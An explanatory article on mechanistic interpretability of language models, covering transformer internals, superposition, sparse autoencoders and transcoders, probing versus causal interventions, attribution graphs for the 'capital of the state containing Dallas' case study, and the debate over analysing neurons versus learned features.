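# Discovering and testing mechanisms inside language models through case studies

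## How a language model computes, and what a claim about its mechanism says

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Its developers choose the architecture and the training procedure. Training then sets the weights, which number in the billions in a large model, none of them labeled with its function. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use the weights, and the activity they produce on particular inputs, to try to work out how a model arrives at its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

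Anyone who has a language model's weights can write out its whole computation exactly, as one gigantic composite function. But Millière and Buckner point out in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that this description would not explain why the network behaves as it does in a given context. An explanation has to identify parts of the computation and correctly describe what they contribute.

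### From text to next-token probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this architecture for translation. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words, word fragments or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. "Camembert" might become "cam", "emb" and "ert". The model then uses a lookup table to convert each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The original transformer used 512 numbers per token, and large models use thousands.

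That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP layer. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream before layer $\ell$, then

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Each step only adds to the stream, so the final stream equals the token's starting vector plus the output of every component. This makes transformers comparatively easy to analyse, because one can ask how much of the final vector came from a particular head. The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, justifies the omission by arguing that, for a fixed input, the step mostly just reweights the contributions.

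At the last position, a final matrix converts the stream into one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. To generate longer text, the model appends a token and runs again.

An MLP layer works within a single position. It computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Vaswani and colleagues used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. The numbers that come out of $\sigma$ are the layer's neurons, 2,048 of them in the original design. Since an MLP layer has no access to other positions, all traffic between tokens goes through the attention heads.

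### One attention head

The original transformer has eight heads in each attention layer, and each head has its own matrices. Take one head at position $i$, and let $x_j$ stand for the residual stream at position $j$. The head computes a query from the current position, and a key and a value from every position up to and including the current one:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j.$$

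The attention score is the match between a query and a key, a dot product divided by the square root of the key's length $d$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Vaswani and colleagues added the division because they suspected that large dot products would leave softmax almost flat, with too little gradient to learn from. Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, and the head adds a weighted sum of values to the stream at position $i$, after one more matrix:

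$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j.$$

Later positions get a score of minus infinity and so a weight of zero. Otherwise the model could copy the text it has to predict.

Scores and weights need separate names because a position's weight also depends on the other positions' scores. For example, if three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth position with a score of 2 lowers the first position's weight to 0.40, even though its match with the query hasn't changed.

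Queries and keys matter only through their product, $q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$, so the combined matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ determines where the head attends. Similarly, $W_O W_V$ determines what the head adds to the stream once it attends. Elhage and colleagues call the path through the query and key matrices the QK circuit and the path through the value and output matrices the OV circuit. To justify treating the two circuits separately, they imagine running a model once to record all the attention weights, then running it again with those weights fixed. In a model with attention heads and no MLP layers, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

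This separation can cause observable errors. In a one-layer model of this kind, a head can learn that "keep … in" often continues with "mind", and "keep … at" with "bay". The QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and the OV circuit then raises the logits of "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit's effect depends only on the word it copies from, "keep", and not on whether "in" or "at" is attending to it. So the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when they read the weights of their one-layer models.

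Those were toy models. In a deep model, earlier heads and MLP layers have already added to the stream at the position of "keep", so a large attention weight on that position doesn't imply that the head is copying anything about the word "keep".

### Neurons, features and superposition

Labeling neurons one by one mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and its activity alone is weak evidence of what the model is computing.

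Researchers have therefore looked for a better unit of analysis, the feature. A feature is a direction or unit in the model's activity that tends to correspond to one recognisable concept. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the token "dog", from which a model may extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Definitions of a feature vary. Rai and colleagues require only that the model's activity encode the property, while Barez and colleagues also require that the feature be causally relevant to the concept's expression in behaviour. Experiments with probes show that a model can encode a property without meeting this second requirement.

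Most methods assume that features are directions, so that the activity $h$ on a given input is roughly a sum

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

with $\phi_i$ the direction of feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its strength. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples in which the representation is not linear.

The superposition hypothesis may explain why features, if they are directions, do not line up with neurons. It proposes that a model encodes more features than it has dimensions. A space can hold only as many directions at right angles to one another as it has dimensions, but a high-dimensional space has room for far more that are almost at right angles. Because the angles are not exact, the features interfere, and one active feature looks like a faint activation of others. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage,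 Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that superposition can happen by training a tiny network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, interference did less harm, and the network stored extra features at oblique angles. They thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

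Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition either. In a counterexample from Bricken and colleagues, a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the model has not packed extra features into it.

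The standard tool for extracting features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a few active features. From an activity vector $x$ it computes feature activations $f$, and from these it rebuilds the vector:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|.$$

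The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction. The sum penalises feature activity, which pushes most features to zero on any one input, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. Researchers usually fix the length of these columns, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening the columns to compensate, without making the features any sparser. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activity vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, and studied one set of 4,096 features closely.

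That training objective does not include what the model does next with the activity. Because the autoencoder was trained without regard to a feature's effects on the output, Bricken and colleagues could use those effects as an independent check on the feature. Until someone makes that check, a feature from a sparse autoencoder is only a candidate. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Sparse autoencoders also fail on unfamiliar data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) attributes this to the encoder, which estimates the active features in a single quick pass, and argues that the failures are not evidence against superposition. Transcoders also use sparse features, but they approximate an MLP layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activity.

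### A mechanism is a causal claim

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) defines a mechanism as a causal chain from an input to an output, a definition it borrows from the literature on causality. A list of features alone does not meet this definition. The paper adds that much work in mechanistic interpretability does not adhere to it. Researchers usually describe such a chain in a model as a circuit, a set of components and the connections between them.

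To call a link in the chain causal is to commit oneself to a prediction: if this internal quantity had a different value, the output would change in this way. Mueller and colleagues measure the size of the change as an indirect effect. Let $V$ be the internal quantity, $v$ its normal value on input $x$, and $v'$ some other value. With $m$ as a measure of the output, such as the probability of a given token,

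$$\mathrm{IE} = m(V = v \mid x) - m(\mathrm{do}(V = v') \mid x).$$

The "do" marks an intervention, in which the experimenter sets the value and lets the rest of the computation run. In the earlier example of the head that links "keep" with "mind", suppose the model gives "mind" a probability of 0.6 after "keep that in". The experimenter replaces the head's output with its output on a similar sentence that lacks "keep", and the probability drops to 0.2, so the indirect effect is 0.4. If the probability had stayed at 0.6, that would be evidence against the claim about the head, however regularly the head is active when "keep" appears. The measured effect also depends on the choice of $v'$, so different replacement values can single out different components.

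A correlational claim, which makes no such prediction, is that some internal activity goes together with some property of the text. The usual evidence is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the model's activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity carries the information. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

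*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested whether a probe can detect a property that a model does not need for its task. The researchers trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One group of networks saw only pairs of sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with any answer. A comparison group saw the same number of ordinary pairs. The researchers then used a probe to predict the tense of new sentences, with chance at 50%. For one architecture, the probe reached 82.79% on the past-tense networks and 82.93% on the comparison networks. Much of this accuracy came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. With randomly initialized vectors, it fell to 63.07% and 63.75%, still above chance. In an artificial task, the researchers inserted the letter "c" into strings at random, where it was irrelevant to the task, and a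 probe could still detect which strings contained it.

The networks in that study were older designs, not transformers. The main comparison establishes that training did not reward the network for using tense, but it does not test whether altering the tense information inside the trained network changes the answer.

Later work on transformers did intervene. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the positions of the objects, but replacing the activity there did not affect the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing the activity flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count. So a probe can miss a cause as well as suggest a false one. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a milder mismatch between decoding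 and control in language models. One can often decode which broader category a word belongs to from the activity of Qwen3 14B, but the directions that carry this information only weakly control the model's word predictions. Decoding and control were both relatively strong in two Llama models, so the size of the mismatch varies between models.

A model can fail to use information it needs. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of the trials where the model had just answered incorrectly, 37 times the chance rate.

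Better probes still do not show whether the model uses the information they find. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a common safeguard, which is to train the same probe on a control task and report how much better it does on the real one. This guards against a probe that learns the task on its own. Testing whether the model uses the information requires changing that information inside the model and observing the output.

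Causal claims also differ in scope. Barez and colleagues distinguish between finding the components behind a capability, which is tested on a whole dataset, and tracing how a model reached its decision on one input. Attribution graphs, which show how features contributed to one another on a single prompt, are of the second kind, as are most case studies. In a case study, researchers propose a chain of internal steps that produces one behaviour in one model on a few prompts, then intervene on those steps to see whether the output changes as predicted.

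## Finding a mechanism without guessing it first

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. Or it may have memorised a similar sentence during training, in which case it doesn't use Texas as an intermediate step.

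There are two ways to find the intermediate steps a model takes to reach an answer. A researcher can guess that the model represents Texas along the way, train a probe for "Texas", and then alter whatever the probe finds. Or she can start from the answer, trace which internal components contributed to it, and only then ask what those components represent. Guessing first takes little work when the guess is right, but it can't find a step that nobody thought of. Tracing can find such steps, but it produces far more material than anyone can read, and the best-known method traces an approximate copy of the model instead of the model itself.

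### The argument for tracing

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the Dallas prompt and many others, and they also defend tracing as a general strategy. Their argument has three premises:

1. Training involves little supervision, so it can give a model mechanisms that nobody anticipates.
2. Thinking of the right hypothesis is often the hardest part of the work, and it will get harder as models become more capable.
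3. Tracing needs fewer guesses in advance than testing hypotheses does.

Few people would deny that premise 1 is sometimes true, but it is unclear how often. Lindsey and colleagues offer as evidence that some of their results surprised them. For example, they expected Claude to improvise its rhymes at the end of each line of verse, but found features for candidate rhymes active before the line began. On whether the case studies revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, they write that "our subjective answer is yes", but add that they did not preregister hypotheses or run a blinded comparison. This weakens the evidence, because people who have seen a result are poor judges of what they would have predicted. A better test would have outside researchers write down their predictions before anyone computed a graph.

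Some of the mechanisms also had precedents. In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion methods paper, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. They found parallel paths, some for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. They acknowledge that Nikankin and colleagues had already described such a "bag of heuristics" by studying neurons. Rediscovering a known mechanism is good evidence that the tool works, but it doesn't support premise 1. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues did add a detail by identifying intermediate features that behave like entries in an addition table, such as one that responds when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9.

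Whether guessing is the hardest step depends on how easy guesses are to test. Lindsey and colleagues concede that a computer can try every option for some details, such as the layer or token position at which a step happens. They also expect AI systems to help generate and check hypotheses, which would make guessing easier still. In favour of tracing, they report that a trained person can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and get the overall picture in one to two hours, before validation. Those times are impressions rather than results from a timed comparison with hypothesis-led work. They also apply only when the method succeeds, which the researchers estimate happens on about a quarter of prompts.

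The times also leave out the one-time training of a second network that tracing requires. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this training would take about 210 hours on an H100 graphics processor for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion.

Tracing needs fewer guesses, but it still needs some. Researchers choose the prompt, assume that sparse features are the right units, and decide what each feature represents. Their labels can be wrong even in easy cases. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 problems, and the plots revealed several mistakes in labels based on text examples alone. For instance, they had labeled a feature as representing sums ending in 5 when it actually represented "6 plus 9". The graphs also show only active features, so if a mechanism works by keeping a feature off, researchers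 won't see it unless they first suspect which feature to add.

So tracing moves much of the guessing from before the measurement to after it. This is still an improvement if an experiment can expose a wrong guess. Lindsey and colleagues finalized their labels and groupings before measuring the effects of any intervention, which at least stopped them from adjusting their explanation to fit the results.

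Even someone who accepts all three premises might not think the tool is worth the effort. In December 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team now picks problems directly relevant to AI safety and measures its progress against them. A team that starts from a known problem has less use for open-ended exploration.

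### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph traces one prompt from its tokens to the output, with features as the nodes in between. Neurons would make poor nodes if most of them are polysemantic, as Ameisen and colleagues believe. Features from a sparse autoencoder are easier to label, but researchers would still have to trace their effects through the nonlinear MLP layers. A transcoder avoids this problem because it learns to produce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input.

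Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations there are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^\ell_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x^\ell\big),$$

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output $y^\ell$ then adds up what all features at this layer and earlier ones write to it:

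$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W^\ell_{\mathrm{dec},i}\rVert\, a^\ell_i\big).$$

As in a sparse autoencoder, the first term penalises a poor imitation and the second penalises feature activity. The tanh function levels off, so strengthening an already strongly active feature adds little to the penalty. Multiplying the activation by the length of the feature's output vectors prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening the vectors to compensate. Sparse autoencoders usually prevent this by fixing the vectors' length. The largest transcoder had 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 10 million for an 18-layer research model.

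The graphs are shorter with a cross-layer transcoder, because its features write to many layers at once. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each exciting the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in layer 1.

The next step is to build a replacement model by swapping every MLP layer's output in the original model for the transcoder's output. On its own, the replacement model is a rough copy, and for the 18-layer model its most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. The researchers chose prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the easiest tokens don't inflate that figure.

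To study a single prompt, they therefore correct the copy. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's estimate, and add the difference back as a constant. These constants appear as error nodes in the graph. They also take the attention weights and normalisation denominators from the original run and hold them fixed, so the graph doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. The corrected copy, which they call the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the two models arrive at the output in the same way.

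With attention frozen, the only nonlinearity left is the threshold on each feature. Everything between one feature's output and another's input is linear, which makes it possible to say exactly how much one contributes to the other. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the source's activation times an effective weight:

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^\top J_\ell\, e_t.$$

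Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector that $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the vector that $t$ uses to read the residual stream. The matrix $J_\ell$ carries the signal from $s$ to $t$ along every path, either directly through the stream or through attention heads. Each head on a path contributes its OV matrix, scaled by the frozen attention weight. A target's input before the threshold is the sum of its incoming edges.

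Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature promoting the word "Austin" has four inputs:

| Source | Activation | Effective weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Dallas feature | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.7 |

The edges add up to 5.0. If the threshold of the "Austin" feature is 1.5, the feature is active with a strength of 5.0. The graph also predicts that flipping the Texas feature from 4 to −4, with the other inputs unchanged, would lower the sum to 1.0. That is below the threshold, so the "Austin" feature would switch off.

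A complete graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and rescale each node's inputs to add up to one. In the example, the Texas feature accounts for 0.4 of the input to the "Austin" feature. If that feature in turn supplies half of the input to the logit for "Austin", and the Texas feature supplies another fifth of it directly, then the Texas feature's total influence on the logit is $0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.4$. For a whole graph with a matrix $M$ of rescaled edges, the influence along paths of every length is

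$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I.$$

By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500. They picked the thresholds by hand to keep the graphs readable.

The last step is manual. Many features in a graph play nearly the same role, so the researchers merge them into groups called supernodes. For example, when the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, so the researchers group the three together. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. The *Fall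 Update* from Neuronpedia, a public site for inspecting the features of open models, describes a later attempt by Giuseppe Birardi, who used extra test prompts to decide which features belong together. On circuits for US capitals, his groups were more interpretable than those from geometric clustering.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues found the two-step route in the graph for the Dallas prompt. A group of features for Dallas excited a group for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" excited a "say a capital" group, which promotes naming a capital city. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both excited features that promote "Austin", and both also fed the output directly.

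The graph also contained direct positive connections from the Dallas features to the Austin features that did not pass through Texas. The model's answer therefore seems to come from both two-step reasoning and a more direct association. A researcher who had tested only for the Texas step could have found it and missed the direct connections.

The account so far describes only the copy. To check the original model, the researchers inhibited one group of features at a time by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model answered with other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left Texas largely unchanged. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something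 other than a capital.

The changes in the output are more convincing evidence than the internal effects because, as Lindsey and colleagues point out, the technique guarantees that the internal effects match the graph for some pairs of features. Ameisen and colleagues needed negative values because setting features to zero often changed the output too little. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism.

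The most telling experiment swapped one state's features for another's. The researchers first traced the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and found a matching graph, with California features in place of the Texas ones. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps with some other places also worked, although places that are not US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

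When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This means that a later step looks up the capital of whichever state the model represents. The Texas features were therefore not just a by-product, active whenever Dallas comes up but unused by the rest of the model, like the tense information that probes found in networks with no use for it. Replacing a by-product would have left "Austin" in place or produced nonsense. But because the researchers suppressed one state and forced in another, the swap does not measure how much of the normal answer depends on this step and how much on the shortcut.

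Other groups have reproduced parts of the case. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. In a demonstration there, suppressing the "capital" step of the Dallas circuit made the model answer "Texas". The research group OpenMOSS has recreated the Dallas graph for Qwen3-1.7B, using sparse components for the attention layers as well as the MLP layers.

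Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a more independent test without a transcoder. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they traced the question through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's own neurons. An automatic procedure picked out 257 neurons with a large effect on the answer. The researchers then selected 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Steering each group changed the model's top answer, except for the group for the word "state". Suppressing the Texas group led the model to name the capitals of other states.

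The six groups match the categories of Lindsey and colleagues. Arora and colleagues knew those categories when they chose 23 neurons out of 257, and they also chose the steering strength for each group, so the match is less striking than they say. Their other result is harder to explain by selection. They varied the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions about state capitals, and could change the top answer from the capital to the state on most of them.

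### How far to trust the copy

Claims about the original model depend on the copy being close enough to it, which Ameisen and colleagues measured in several ways. For the 18-layer model, the largest transcoder used an average of 88 active features per token and left a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 235 features and 21.7%, so the copy was worse for the model the team used for most of its case studies.

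Older methods had a similar problem. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, calculated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. That was the effect of one autoencoder at one layer, and a circuit needs several. Adding the errors back, as Ameisen and colleagues do, restores the correct output but doesn't explain what the transcoder missed.

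Error nodes show how large that part is on a given prompt. They have no inputs, so a path traced back to one of them stops there. For a sentence ending "Examiner interviews are available via telephone", 61% of the influence on the final word traced back to the tokens of the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% traced back to the prompt. The method can fail entirely on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for malware with its letters scrambled, Claude refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace the source of the refusal.

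Even where the features work, they may divide the model's concepts too finely. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders had more specialised features. This is called feature splitting. It is one reason why researchers have to group features in the graphs by hand. It also makes it harder to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism, since different features may represent the same concept.

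A more basic worry is that a transcoder could reproduce every MLP output perfectly on its training data and still have learned a different computation, one whose outputs would differ from the original's on unfamiliar inputs. This may explain the short path in the Copenhagen example. The graph from separate transcoders contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced one another over several layers, but the cross-layer graph did not. If the original model also uses this reinforcement, the cross-layer graph is simpler but less faithful.

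To test for such differences, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the original model and the copy in the same way and compared the results. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and recorded the effect on later features. The effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences in the graphs, which is high enough to make the graphs useful for choosing experiments.

In the 18-layer model, they also compared how a disturbance changed the internal states of the copy and the original. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies then grew considerably from layer to layer. Larger transcoders were better at reconstruction but, if anything, slightly less faithful on this test, so adding features may not solve the problem. A short link between two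 features is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain, unless an intervention on the original model has confirmed the end of the chain.

### Doing without the copy

Researchers would avoid all of these problems if they could study a model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with neurons, and the transcoders did better on every metric. But they included only neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold. Arora and colleagues object that this omits the obvious test of running the same kind of gradient-based tracing on the neurons themselves.

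Their own tracing method multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient of the output, treating the attention weights and some other nonlinear terms as constants when it computes the gradient. The calculation therefore uses a simplified version of the model, but they then test the original model. They used sentences such as "The athlete that the managers …", where the verb has to agree with "managers". In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were nearly enough to preserve the model's preference for the correct verb form when every other neuron was set to its average value. That made neuron circuits about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features.

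Arora and colleagues think earlier studies missed this because they measured neurons at the wrong place. The usual baseline was the output of the MLP layer, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger than circuits built from the neurons. The benchmark result is weaker evidence about transcoders, since the comparison there was with sparse autoencoders.

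In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had found one of the original examples of superposition, a circuit in an image model in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the same shape.

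He also trained improved versions of that image model, InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. When he changed the architecture but kept the model's size and training data the same, he found 99–100% of them easy to interpret. He attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to growth during training, in which a neuron extends from one function to neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

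Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary, and warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. By contrast, the median neuron in the small one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023 scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

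*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire co-written by Cammarata, reports more systematic measurements. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLP blocks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in those blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons do. Another model, given only a neuron's description, could predict with 95% accuracy whether that neuron would fire on a passage.

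The 95% is for distinguishing passages that activate the neuron from random text. This is a fairly easy test because most random text has nothing to do with any given neuron. The researchers also used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

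The replies so far dispute how much follows from this. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post covering 23 open models, measured how many neurons each must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because larger models have so many more neurons. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, non-expert models. The post adds that the method Tigges and colleagues used left one always-active block of their model untouched. Counting that block, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%.

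Work from the Anthropic Fellows Program also supports analyzing models in terms of neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes "John" when the prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel, and also when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output has the same effect for both prompts. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

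But neurons have not replaced trained tools in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose the neurons. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the companies with closed models knows whether the findings carry over to those models, and that the results depend on the prompts, whereas safety researchers care most about behaviour in unexpected situations.

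Much of the disagreement over whether to use transcoder features or neurons is about which drawbacks to accept. A transcoder describes Claude 3.5 Haiku with a few hundred features per token, but it leaves a fifth of the MLP output unexplained and may get some of the connections wrong. Neurons are part of the model, so they leave none of that output unexplained, but describing a large model takes hundreds of thousands of them per token. Circuits for a single behaviour are far smaller, yet Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete one has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They had to leave out most of the 257 neurons in their circuit to draw a readable diagram.

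The choice between transcoder features and neurons makes little difference to the main finding in the Dallas case. Researchers found a Texas step they could manipulate in two different models, using features in one and neurons in the other. The evidence for a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin is weaker, because the connection appears in a copy of one model and none of the experiments described here isolated it in the original.

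## Testing a proposed mechanism by intervening on the model

To test an attribution graph, researchers change some of the activity inside the original model and compare the result with what the graph predicts. The result depends on what replaces the normal activity and on which other components can react to the change. A poorly chosen intervention can make an important component look useless, or make one that normally does nothing look important.

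### Types of intervention

Ablation removes a component's contribution. In zero ablation, the researcher sets the component's output to zero and measures how much worse the model performs. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review of such work, describes how Michel and colleagues tested the 144 attention heads of BERT, an older language model, and found that most contributed little. But zeroing a head can cause damage unrelated to the behaviour under study, because later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant. Mean ablation instead replaces the component's output with its average over a set of prompts, which keeps what the prompts have in common and removes what varies between them.

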